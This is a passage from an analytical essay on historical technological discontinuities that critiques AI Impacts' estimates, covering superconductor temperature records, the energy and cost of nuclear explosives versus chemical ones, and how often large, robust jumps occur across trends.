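| 1911 to 1986 | 0.41 | 28 years |
| 1911 to 1987 | 1.17 | 9.3 years |
| 1973 to 1987 | 5.0 | 1.4 years |
| 1986 to 1987 | 58 | about 1 year late |

With the later date, the jump falls just short of ten years even on AI Impacts' own choice of trend. The bismuth compound was also the third fast record in a row, after 35 K and 93 K, so AI Impacts' usual rule would start a new trend there. On any trend that starts in 1973 or later, the discontinuity disappears, though the rate of progress still changes, as it did with supersonic aircraft after 1956. Grace reads the whole episode as a new technology that brought a new rate of progress, more than as a single jump.

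### Records with and without pressure

The new rate lasted only a few years at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The mercury copper oxide Hg1223 reached 133 K in 1993, and no one beat it for more than three decades. Under high pressure, the record kept rising. The same compound reached 164 K in 1994 at 31 gigapascals, or about 300,000 atmospheres, and researchers then turned to *hydrides*, compounds rich in hydrogen. The strong-coupling formula favours light ions, and hydrogen has the lightest. The common view, according to Sadovskii's *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in Eliashberg-McMillan theory* (2024), is that the standard phonon theory covers the hydrides.

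| Date | Record at atmospheric pressure | Record at any pressure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1986 | 40 K | 52 K |
| 1994 | 133 K | 164 K |
| 2015 | 133 K | about 200 K |
| 2019 | 133 K | 260 K |
| March 2026 | 151 K | 260 K |

The middle column shows a short burst followed by a long pause, while the right-hand column shows progress continuing until 2019. AI Impacts mixes the two when it reports that progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year. The faster rate matches a line from 35 K in 1986 to the compressed hydrogen sulphide of 2015. At atmospheric pressure, progress averaged 3.4 K a year over the same period, and all of that gain came by 1993.

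Hydrogen sulphide was not a discontinuity, even though hydrides were a new class of record-holding material. It raised the record by about 36 K, but 21 years had passed since the previous record. Four years later, lanthanum hydride added another 60 K. That increase came about 28 years earlier than expected from the average rate of progress since 1911, but only six or seven years earlier than expected from the average rate since 1986.

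The hydrides are of little use for power lines, because superconductivity at 260 K required a pressure of 190 gigapascals, nearly two million atmospheres. Critical temperature has never been a complete guide to usefulness. When the record was 23 K, the accelerator laboratory Fermilab built its magnets to run at 4.6 K, because it also needed a material that could carry large currents in strong magnetic fields. In March 1987, Bertram Batlogg of Bell Laboratories predicted that within ten years "we will be living in a different world". Garisto writes that YBCO proved unsuitable for industry. This is too harsh, because fusion companies now wind magnets from closely related compounds, though such uses took decades to arrive.

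### Claims that failed

The field has a long record of false alarms. In *Superconductivity at 155 K* (1987), Ovshinsky, Young and colleagues reported zero resistance at that temperature in a compound containing fluorine, but ten months later physicists still put the record at 125 K. In early 1987 several groups also saw resistance drop sharply near 240 K in mixed samples, and Chu thought, wrongly, that superconductivity at that temperature might be close.

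More recent claims reached room temperature. A group led by Ranga Dias at the University of Rochester reported a superconductor at about 15 °C under extreme pressure in 2020, and another at about 21 °C under much lower pressure in 2023. *Nature* published both papers and later retracted them. Also in 2023, a South Korean team announced that a lead compound called LK-99 superconducted well above room temperature at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories could not reproduce this, and traced the drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide. A data series that includes claims like these without waiting for replication will show false jumps.

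### The 2026 record

The record at atmospheric pressure rose to 151 K in 2026. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, started with the mercury compound from 1993 and tried to preserve the higher superconducting temperature it reaches under pressure. They squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre wide between two diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 K and then released the pressure quickly. The best crystal superconducted at 158 K under 18.9 gigapascals and at 151 K after the release. Other samples treated at 4.2 K superconducted at 147 to 149 K afterwards, and one released at 77 K did so at only 139 K. The team suspects that strain or defects hold the crystal in its altered state.

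Larger currents moved the drop in resistance to lower temperatures, as expected in a superconductor. A magnetic test showed that about 78 per cent of one sample was superconducting, though by then it had warmed up and its critical temperature had fallen to about 140 K. One sample lasted at least three days at 77 K, but warming another to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K. A different sample once showed signs of superconductivity at 172 K, but the team could not repeat the result.

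Part of the 18 K gain may also come from how the transition temperature is defined. The new figures are the temperatures at which resistance starts to fall rapidly, and by that definition one crystal had already reached 137 K before the treatment, under only light pressure.

The new record still stood in June, according to Cold Facts' *Scientists break 30 year superconductivity record at normal pressure* (2026). It is not a discontinuity, because a gain of 18 K would have taken about 11 years at the average rate between 1911 and 1993, and this one took more than 30.

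### A new estimate of the limit

Physicists have also revised their estimate of the maximum critical temperature for ordinary phonon superconductors at atmospheric pressure. In 2025 Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues used machine learning to screen 100 million compounds, and calculated the properties of 20,000 metals in detail. According to Centro de Física de Materiales' *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, they concluded that the maximum is probably 100 to 120 K. The reason is close to Anderson's. Materials with very fast vibrations rarely also have strong coupling. Some hydrogen-rich compounds approach the limit in theory, but most are unstable and would be very hard to make.

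This limit is three or four times the old one and rests on far more evidence than McMillan had. But like his, it describes only the materials examined so far, and no law of physics rules out an exception. It also does not apply to the copper oxides, whose record superconducting temperature has been above 120 K since 1988.

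## Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar in nuclear explosives

The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945 weighed about 4,600 kilograms and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. It released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, while the best chemical explosive then known was not quite twice as powerful as TNT. Energy per dollar did not clearly jump, because on the usual estimates the first bombs cost more than TNT with the same energy.

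Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar both matter because an aircraft can lift only so much weight and a government can buy only so many bombs.

### Chemical bonds and nuclei

When TNT explodes, its atoms rearrange into new molecules. Each TNT molecule releases about 10 electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single atoms. Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus in two, releases about 200 million electronvolts per atom of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. A TNT molecule and a uranium-235 atom have almost the same mass, so fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram.

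Most of that ratio follows from the formula for the energy of two electric charges near each other:

energy ∝ charge × charge ÷ distance

In a molecule, single charges sit about a ten-billionth of a metre apart. When a uranium nucleus splits, its two halves carry about 46 charges each and start some 7,000 times closer together, so the electrical energy between them is about 46 × 46 × 7,000, or 15 million, times greater. The halves repel each other and fly apart, and their motion carries most of the energy released by fission.

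Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that nuclear explosives release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones because nuclear reactions draw on the strong force, which binds the nucleus, while chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force. But the energy that fission releases comes mostly from the electrical repulsion between protons, which the strong force holds close together in the nucleus.

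Grace compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, coal 24, and compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel on the list, 142. Uranium holds about 80 million megajoules. The weakest nuclear source listed is the slow decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It releases about 4,000 times as much energy as hydrogen fuel, and nothing on the list falls between the two.

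A material is explosive because it releases energy quickly, not because it stores a lot of it. Coal holds five times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but it burns only as fast as air can reach it. TNT needs no air and releases its energy almost at once.

### From 17 million to 4,500

The *relative effectiveness factor* of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of that explosive. The factor varies somewhat with the task, since an explosive that cuts steel well may be less good at moving earth, but these differences are tiny compared with the jump that came with the first nuclear weapons in 1945.

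| Explosive | Relative effectiveness factor |
|---|---|
| Gunpowder, around 800 | about 0.5 |
| TNT | 1 |
| Hexanitrobenzene, 1942 | 1.8 |
| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | about 4,500 |
| Mark 41 bomb, about 1960 | about 5 million |
| Uranium-235, if every atom splits | about 17 million |

The last figure comes from Wellerstein's *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013). It is a little below 20 million because some of the energy escapes or comes out too late to add to the explosion.

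The Nagasaki bomb fell far short of 17 million because the factor in the table counts the weight of the whole weapon. The bomb released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which would take the complete fission of little more than one kilogram of material, or about one part in 4,000 of the bomb's weight. Dividing 17 million by 4,000 gives roughly the factor in the table. The remaining weight was nuclear material that did not split, the casing, and the other parts the bomb needed to work.

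AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* points out that this comparison slightly understates the jump, because the chemical figures cover only the explosive, without a casing. Britain's Grand Slam, a conventional bomb also used in 1945, weighed 9,900 kilograms and had the power of about 6,500 kilograms of TNT, a factor of 0.66 for the whole bomb. The Nagasaki bomb was nearly 7,000 times as powerful per kilogram.

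Progress stayed very fast after 1945. Within about fifteen years, the Mark 41, which Wellerstein identifies as the most efficient weapon in the American stockpile, released more than a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the Nagasaki bomb. The first atomic bombs had broken the old trend and started a faster one, as the Fairey Delta 2 did with its airspeed record. The faster trend soon ended. The weapon designer Theodore Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best improvement over conventional explosives so far, a factor of about 6 million, was probably close to the practical limit.

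### Seven thousand years of progress

AI Impacts measured the jump against an exponential trend from early gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene:

growth rate = ln(1.8 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 ≈ 0.00112 a year

size in years = ln(4,500 ÷ 1.8) ÷ 0.00112 − 3 ≈ 7,000

The power of explosives doubled less than twice in more than 1,100 years, then more than eleven times at once.

The list of explosives leaves out many improvements between these two, but they would not change the average rate. AI Impacts checked that no explosive before the atomic bomb had a higher factor than hexanitrobenzene. It also tried a straight line, and an exponential that ignores the early gunpowder, and reports that under both the jump equals more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The straight-line figure is actually far higher, because a gain of 4,500 at the old rate of about 0.001 a year would take some four million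 years.

A stricter test starts the trend in the 1840s, when chemists discovered guncotton, which has a factor of about 1.1. Progress from then until 1942 was more than four times as fast as the thousand-year average. The atomic bomb was still about 1,500 years ahead of this faster trend.

We cannot use these figures to predict when chemists would have matched the atomic bomb, because chemical bonds cannot hold that much energy. Chemical explosives have continued to improve slowly. Octanitrocubane, which chemists first made in 1999, has a relative effectiveness factor of about 2.4, compared with 1 for TNT.

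### From fission to the first test

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) traces the American bomb from the discovery of fission to the bomb's use six and a half years later. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team bombarded it with neutrons (uncharged particles found in nuclei), but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that uranium broke into much lighter elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

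Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had already thought of a nuclear *chain reaction* in 1933. If each split nucleus released neutrons that split more than one other nucleus, the number of fissions would grow exponentially. In spring 1939 a team in Paris published measurements showing that uranium released enough neutrons for this. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that August and persuaded him to support research, but the American committee in charge had little money and achieved little.

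The main advance came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in February 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235. An earlier published estimate had been in tons. Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable. According to a history from the US Department of Energy, the committee's report greatly improved the prospects of building a bomb during the war. The American government made its bomb project a top priority in September 1942, with General Leslie Groves in charge. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

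The Manhattan Project spent about $15 million in the three years before Groves took over and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak in 1944 it used about 0.4 per cent of US GDP and employed some 125,000 people. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Grace's post gives $19 billion in dollars of the time, which is ten times too high. By August 1945 the project had cost nearly two-thirds as much as all the other bombs, mines and grenades the United States bought for the war. Its total cost equalled only about nine days of American military spending.

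### A new source of energy

The simplest explanation of the jump is that explosives switched from chemical to nuclear energy. AI Impacts favours this view and expects a similar jump if people ever find a way to store energy in nuclear rather than chemical form.

The gap between chemical and nuclear energy explains why such a large jump was possible, but not why the first nuclear weapon used so much of that potential. The jet engine also had far more potential than the propeller, but the first jet to hold the airspeed record was barely ahead of the trend. Grace makes the same point with jet-powered cars. Engineers often introduce a technology when it is barely better than the old one and improve it later, and the first nuclear explosive could in principle have been no better than TNT.

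In other uses, nuclear energy had started at very low power. Radium gives off nuclear energy continuously, but so slowly that a gram produces only a fraction of a watt. The first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in December 1942, initially ran at half a watt. If the measure were engine power, nuclear energy would have started far below the steam engine.

### Spending and late discovery

The project spent more than a hundred times as much in its second three years as in its first three, but this spending mostly affected the date of the jump rather than its size. If the United States had spent less each year and finished in 1965, the 7,000-year jump would have been about 20 years smaller.

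The first tests by later nuclear powers show that a country could develop the bomb more slowly than the United States without first building a series of weak ones. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. They had different budgets and started at different times, but each country's first test released the energy of at least 20,000 tons of TNT. The four programs were not independent, however, since all four countries knew that the American bomb had worked, and Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about it.

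Grace found it odd that a huge increase in spending coincided with a huge advance that did not depend on it. She suggests that the minimum size of the project may explain the spending. A government that cannot buy a slightly better explosive for a little money may decide to buy a vastly better one for a lot, even if it would have chosen the smaller improvement had that been available. The war also made governments willing to pay more for any weapon, and to pay for faster development. The American project developed several production methods at once so that the failure of one would not delay the bomb.

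The late discovery of fission is another possible cause. Nothing in ordinary chemistry drew attention to nuclear energy. Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the project, that burning a fuel reduces its mass by too little for even the most sensitive balance to detect. Fission turns almost a thousandth of the uranium's mass into energy, about 20 million times the fraction that TNT loses when it explodes.

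By the time physicists understood fission, the United States was rich enough to build the necessary factories within a few years. If physicists had understood it in 1838, governments might have waited a century until they could afford a bomb, and the first to build one would probably have done so when it was only just worth the price. When the discovery comes late, the bomb may be a bargain from the start. The timing affects power less than cost, because the first successful bomb could have been equally powerful in either case.

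If Fermi's team had recognised fission in 1934, the bomb might have arrived several years earlier, but there is no obvious reason it would have been weaker.

### The critical mass

A chain reaction in uranium needs enough uranium in one place. In a small piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus, so the reaction dies out. A larger piece has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The *critical mass* is the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction.

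An ordinary explosive has no critical mass, so a chemist can test a new one by the gram. The MAUD Committee (1941) called it an "outstanding difficulty" that nobody could test the main principle of the atomic bomb on a small scale. Even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money to make.

Grace argues that the first nuclear weapons could not have been weak. To explode less powerfully for its weight, a bomb would have to contain less nuclear material or lose more of its neutrons, and either change might prevent the chain reaction. She thinks that if people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then suddenly had powerful ones.

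The critical mass is like the launch speed a ballistic missile needs to cross an ocean, because anything that meets the minimum is already far beyond the old technology. It differs from the range threshold in transatlantic flight, since aircraft improved for years before any could cross the Atlantic, while there were no small nuclear explosives to improve before 1945.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that nuclear weapons can be very weak. In the 1960s the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, whose warhead had a yield equal to 10 to 20 tons of TNT. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released so little energy that observers at first wondered whether it was nuclear.

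The arithmetic of chain reactions supports the objection. It takes about 80 doublings to go from one fission to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. If a reaction stops ten doublings early, it releases only about a thousandth of the energy. For the Nagasaki bomb, that would have equaled about 20 tons of TNT, little more than four times the bomb's own weight. So a critical mass is the minimum needed to start a chain reaction, but it does not guarantee a large explosion.

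Another commenter replied that Grace was writing about energy per kilogram, not total energy. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it released roughly 450 to 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Wellerstein quotes Taylor's figure of about 500 times TNT for the least efficient warheads powered only by fission. If the first atomic bomb had been that inefficient, it would still have been about 5,000 years ahead of the trend.

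This reply is strong but incomplete, because Taylor's figure describes warheads that designers had finished and accepted, and a first attempt could have been worse. Before the July test, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory bet on the result, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose 300 tons. In a bomb of the same weight, that yield would have meant a factor of about 65 and a jump of 3,200 years. The jump would have been below 100 years only if the bomb had released less than about 9 tons, or one two-thousandth of its actual energy.

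The same commenter also asked whether a weak bomb would have been significantly easier to build in 1945. If it took as much work as a strong one, no one would have deliberately built it first. Later history suggests that small bombs were not easier to build. In Wellerstein's comparison of American weapons, very light ones usually gave less energy per kilogram, and they came after the heavy ones. An explosion equivalent to a few tons of TNT in 1945 would have been a failed test of a large bomb, and the project would probably have tried again instead of putting that bomb into service.

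The gap between chemical and nuclear energy therefore explains the size of the jump, and the need for a critical mass explains why there were no cheap, weak weapons in between. Feeble bombs were physically possible, so Grace's claim that they "weren't an option" is too strong, but it is a reasonable description of what a government would have chosen to build.

### The cost of a ton of explosive energy

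AI Impacts compared costs by dividing the price of a bomb by its energy in tons of TNT. The table gives the resulting estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

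The average cost is the cost of the whole project divided by the energy of the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests, counted as 20,000 tons of TNT each. The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb, excluding the factories and research that the country had already paid for. By either figure, energy from the first atomic bombs cost more than energy from TNT. AI Impacts did not calculate a jump in years, because it had no long series of earlier prices.

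The marginal figure comes from an airfield conversation before the Nagasaki flight, when an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost and Sweeney answered "About $25 million". Ord's figures suggest that the type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima cost much more. Dividing the operating costs of the plants that produced its uranium by the number of bombs they could supply gives about $97 million each. But Oppenheimer estimated that the cost of a bomb from the existing plants would fall to around $1 million. At a yield of 20,000 tons of TNT per bomb, that is less than $700 a ton in 2014 dollars, or about a fifteenth of the price of TNT.

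The TNT price is weak evidence too. AI Impacts dates it to 1920, but its footnote cites a congressional hearing on a 1918 spending bill, so the price is about 25 years older than the bombs. It also covers only the explosive, while the price of an atomic bomb covers a complete weapon. Steel casings, fuses and the work of filling the casings would raise the cost of conventional bombs.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, similarly compares the bomb's cost of $25 million with $21 million for the equivalent TNT. (She gives the bomb's energy as 200,000 tons of TNT, but the price fits 20,000.) She suggests elsewhere that the costs were close because the United States kept spending more to finish the bomb sooner, until it was no better value than older weapons. But this explanation would apply to the total cost, including the factories, which was about ten times the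 cost of the TNT. The marginal cost and the price of TNT may be close only because two poor estimates happened to coincide.

### Damage per dollar

Armies buy bombs for the damage they do, and damage grows more slowly than energy. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance at which it can wreck a building grows with the cube root of its energy. The area it wrecks grows with the square of that distance:

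area ∝ energy^(2/3)

An explosion with a thousand times as much energy destroys only a hundred times the area. By this rule, a single explosion of 20,000 tons does as much damage as about 740 well-spaced explosions of one ton each. *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (War Department, 1947) similarly estimates that the atomic bomb did only as much blast damage as 800 to 900 tons of TNT would in smaller, efficiently scattered charges.

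The jump by weight was still very large. Taking the bomb as equivalent to 850 tons of TNT gives a factor of about 185 and a jump of roughly 4,100 years. But the atomic bomb then compares much less favourably on cost, because 850 tons of TNT costs far less than 20,000 tons.

Delivery costs favored the atomic bomb. A single aircraft carried it, while conventional bombers carrying 6 tons each would need about 140 flights to drop 850 tons. In December 1945 Oppenheimer told a Senate committee that delivering conventional explosive had cost about $10 a pound, a figure he called not "crazy" but possibly unreliable. The bookseller John Ptak (2019) reprints the testimony. At that price, 10,000 tons would cost $200 million to deliver, and Oppenheimer said an atomic bomb and its delivery would cost far less. He concluded that atomic bombs were more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10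 to 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed.

The next table applies Oppenheimer's figure of $10 a pound to the estimates of a bomb's cost, all in dollars of the time. Conventional bombing would cost $400 million to match the bomb's energy and about $17 million to match its blast damage.

| Cost of one atomic bomb | Compared with the same energy | Compared with the same blast damage |
|---|---|---|
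| $1 million (Oppenheimer's estimate for existing plants) | 400 times cheaper | 17 times cheaper |
| $25 million (Sweeney's figure) | 16 times cheaper | 1.5 times dearer |
| $210 million (average of nine bombs) | about half the cost | 12 times dearer |

These comparisons are rough. They leave out the cost of flying the atomic bomb, which was small beside most of these sums. They also leave out the damage it did by fire and radiation, and assume that conventional bombers could space their bombs perfectly, which they could not. These last two simplifications make the atomic bomb look less cost-effective than it was.

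William Shockley, later a co-inventor of the transistor, made another estimate for the American government in late 1945. He put the cost of destroying a square mile at $600,000 with atomic bombs and $6.5 million with conventional ones, according to *William Shockley on the Economics of the "Atomic Bomb Art"* (Ptak, 2008). The War Department put the area destroyed in each Japanese city at 3.5 to 7 square miles, so Shockley's estimate implies that a bomb cost about $2 million to $4 million. Like Oppenheimer, he must have left out most of the money already spent on development.

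The answer therefore depends mainly on whether to count the cost of the factories. By 1946 that money had already been spent, so the atomic bomb may have been a bargain for an official deciding whether to make another one. An official deciding in 1942 whether to start would have had to include the factories, which made up most of the cost. The MAUD Committee had told the British government that uranium would be "considerably cheaper" than ordinary explosives for the same energy or damage, but it expected the plant to cost £5 million, or $20 million. Ord finds that the American plants for that type of bomb cost more than 40 times as much.

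The average cost per bomb also fell as more were built. If each further bomb cost $1 million, the total cost, including the original investment, would match that of conventional bombing for the same damage after about 120 bombs, a number the American stockpile passed in 1949. This estimate ignores spending on new factories after the war, but it suggests that the cost of destruction may have fallen over several years instead of all at once.

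One general theory of progress holds that if possible projects gradually become cheaper, people should start each one when it is only just worth doing, so no new technology should suddenly be a great bargain. As Grace notes, the history of the atomic bomb does not fit this theory, although the similar prices of the bomb and TNT seem to. No government had previously considered an atomic bomb and rejected it as slightly too expensive, because a few years earlier most physicists did not think it possible.

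Grace also suggests that progress may be smoother on measures people care about, because they search harder for small improvements. She guesses that nuclear weapons could be an exception, with a bigger jump in the full cost of bombing than in the cost of explosive energy, because aircraft and crews cost much more than the bombs they carried. Oppenheimer's and Shockley's figures support that guess, although both compared an estimated price for future atomic bombs with the actual cost of a whole bombing campaign.

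### Reactor fuel and electricity

Nuclear fuel brought a similar jump in energy per kilogram to power stations. Natural uranium in an ordinary reactor yields about 440,000 megajoules of heat per kilogram, some 18,000 times as much as coal, even though most of its atoms never split. But there was no such jump in electricity per dollar. The first American nuclear power station, opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, produced electricity at several times the cost of a coal-fired one.

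Fuel is only part of the price of electricity. If it makes up half the cost at a coal-fired station, free fuel would at most halve the price. A nuclear station also needs a reactor, heavy shielding and safety systems, which cost much more to build than a coal furnace. Low weight also matters far less for a power station's fuel than for a bomb that an aircraft has to carry.

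## How common large jumps have been

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, each the history of one measure, in 21 subjects such as ship size and explosives. Grace (2020) lists ten events found this way as large, robust discontinuities, meaning clear breaks worth at least a century of earlier progress. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of 1918), Alcock and Brown's flight, New York's George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the R-7 missile and the superconductor YBCO.

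| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten events account for 14 large, robust jumps because one event can affect several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, since AI Impacts tracked the height of structures in several ways. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for cargo capacity and displacement, as does the 1919 flight, for passengers and weapons. Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of jumps, because anyone can define more measures that are nearly the same.

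### What the percentages count

AI Impacts' most quoted figure is that 12 out of 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had a large, robust jump. The researchers examined periods ranging from two years, for an image-recognition contest, to thousands of years, for building. Counting by subject instead of by trend gives nine out of 21, or 43 per cent.

The chance in any one year is far smaller. Trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or 0.1 per cent. AI Impacts calculated the rate for each trend and averaged them, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Explosives had one such jump in 1,145 years, a rate of just under 0.1 per cent, while superconducting temperature had one in 82 years, or 1.2 per cent. Pooling the years from all the trends gives a rate of only about 0.02 per cent, even with smaller jumps included. That figure is a poor guide to modern technology, because a few trends include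 very long stretches of prehistory with hardly any data. The altitude series, for example, starts 350,000 years ago.

The average of 0.1 per cent probably understates the modern rate for these trends. Eleven of the 14 large, robust jumps happened after 1850. That would be 0.17 per cent a year if all 38 trends had covered every year from 1850 to 2020, but many covered less, so the rate was higher. Part of the difference may come from better records, since AI Impacts doesn't count a jump as robust if the data are too thin. The rate does not seem to have kept rising, since seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size had happened by 1960.

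Large, robust jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points but 14 per cent of total progress. The second figure is also an average over trends, which vary greatly. Nearly all the progress from gunpowder to the Nagasaki bomb came in one step. In superconductors, YBCO accounted for 58 of the 129 kelvins gained between 1911 and 1993. Most trends had no such jump, and among those that did, the average share was 38 per cent. When progress is measured in logarithms, the overall share is 16 per cent.

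### Trends chosen because they looked abrupt

The researchers looked for trends likely to contain large jumps, so these figures don't apply to technology in general. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

The bound could be very loose. Suppose only 5 per cent of all trends contain a large, robust jump, but people are nine times as likely to suggest a trend if it has one. Then 32 per cent of the suggested trends would contain one, which is the share AI Impacts found. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the 32 per cent can't be corrected for this bias.

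The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they covered only part of the history of many trends and had poor data for some periods. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had first supposed, though still not very common. At first, many suggested cases turned out not to be jumps, and she took the shortage of good examples as a sign that few existed. The project later found many jumps where nobody was specifically looking for them, but a lot of these were not robust, and she is unsure how much they matter.

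### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology because its editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not.

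He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies in the sample. They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA). With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent from sampling error alone.

Sempere then assumed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. That leaves four out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounds to about 10 per cent. This estimate is much lower than AI Impacts' 32 per cent, as expected from a less selected sample, but it depends on the assumed reduction from 12 to four.

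To estimate the yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, but this includes long periods when almost nothing happened, as in aviation, which he dates from 630 BC. The average was 88 years when he left out printing and counted only from 1750, or from the technology's start if that was later. He treats this as a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for a technology that has a jump at some point, and about 0.1 per cent a year for technologies in general.

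The last figure matches AI Impacts' average but is probably too high on Sempere's own data. The 88 years end at the first jump and leave out the years since, during which a technology may not have jumped again. An 8 per cent chance spread over the 270 years from 1750 to 2020 is only 0.03 per cent a year, or somewhat more if many of the technologies are younger than that. Sempere warns against reading too much into the conversion from waiting times to yearly chances.

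### Objections to the sample

The classifications rest on one person's judgement, and Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. His notes in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020) show how loose the standard was. He rated aviation's jump as big because the Wright brothers were more capable than earlier pioneers, and petroleum's because the industry began to grow rapidly around 1850. Neither reason involves comparing a new record with an earlier trend. He also counted transistors as a big jump, even though he acknowledged that the most important type was initially worse than its rival. He rated glassmaking's jump only medium, although a machine cut the cost of 144 bottles from $1.80 to about 11 cents.

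Relying on judgement did let Sempere include cases that lack good figures, such as the printing press. AI Impacts found a jump of 180 years in the number of books produced, but it had only one figure for every fifty or a hundred years, and nearby centuries showed jumps almost as large. The price of books also fell sharply, but it had fallen about as much not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. AI Impacts therefore did not call either jump robust. Sempere thinks that requiring good figures excludes real discontinuities with poor records.

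A commenter writing for AI Impacts compared the two projects. AI Impacts had studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausibly having a big jump. It found discontinuities in three, all large and robust, so Sempere's assumption of a third looked about right or a little low. But the commenter objected that some categories, such as robotics, are very broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad category contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include at least one jump, and the rate for a single technology could be much lower than Sempere's figure.

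Sempere replied by sorting the 50 into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24 per cent. Medium jumps were more common in broad categories, at 29 per cent against 10 per cent, which gives the objection some support. He also pointed out that broad fields may attract more money and talent, and that a breakthrough in one part of a broad field improves the whole field less. These percentages represent only about five big jumps in 21 broad categories and seven in 29 narrow ones, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Sempere also judged which categories were broad himself, partly by intuition. His sample is better evidence than AI Impacts' for how common jumps are in general, but 10 per cent is still a rough guess.

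### Product features

AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how closely they track what people want. A *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is good to have but is not the main point. A *performance* measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day, is closer to the purpose. A *value* measure, such as the price of books, also accounts for cost. AI Impacts separated measures of products, which people use, from technical measures such as superconducting temperature.

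| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The three measures of value had none, but value was hardest to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed some jumps.

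This striking contrast is less solid than it looks. Tall structures and Royal Navy warships account for more than a third of the 88 jumps. AI Impacts measured structures in four overlapping ways, and the warships' jumps all disappear if the ships' size follows a hyperbola. Features are also easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find. And people may be better at spotting jumps in features, in which case the features they suggested would have more jumps than features in general.

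The three measures of speed across the Atlantic had 16 jumps between them and involve four of the ten large, robust events. The range threshold explains some of these, but the measures also share many records. For example, Columbus's second voyage counts as a large jump in all three.

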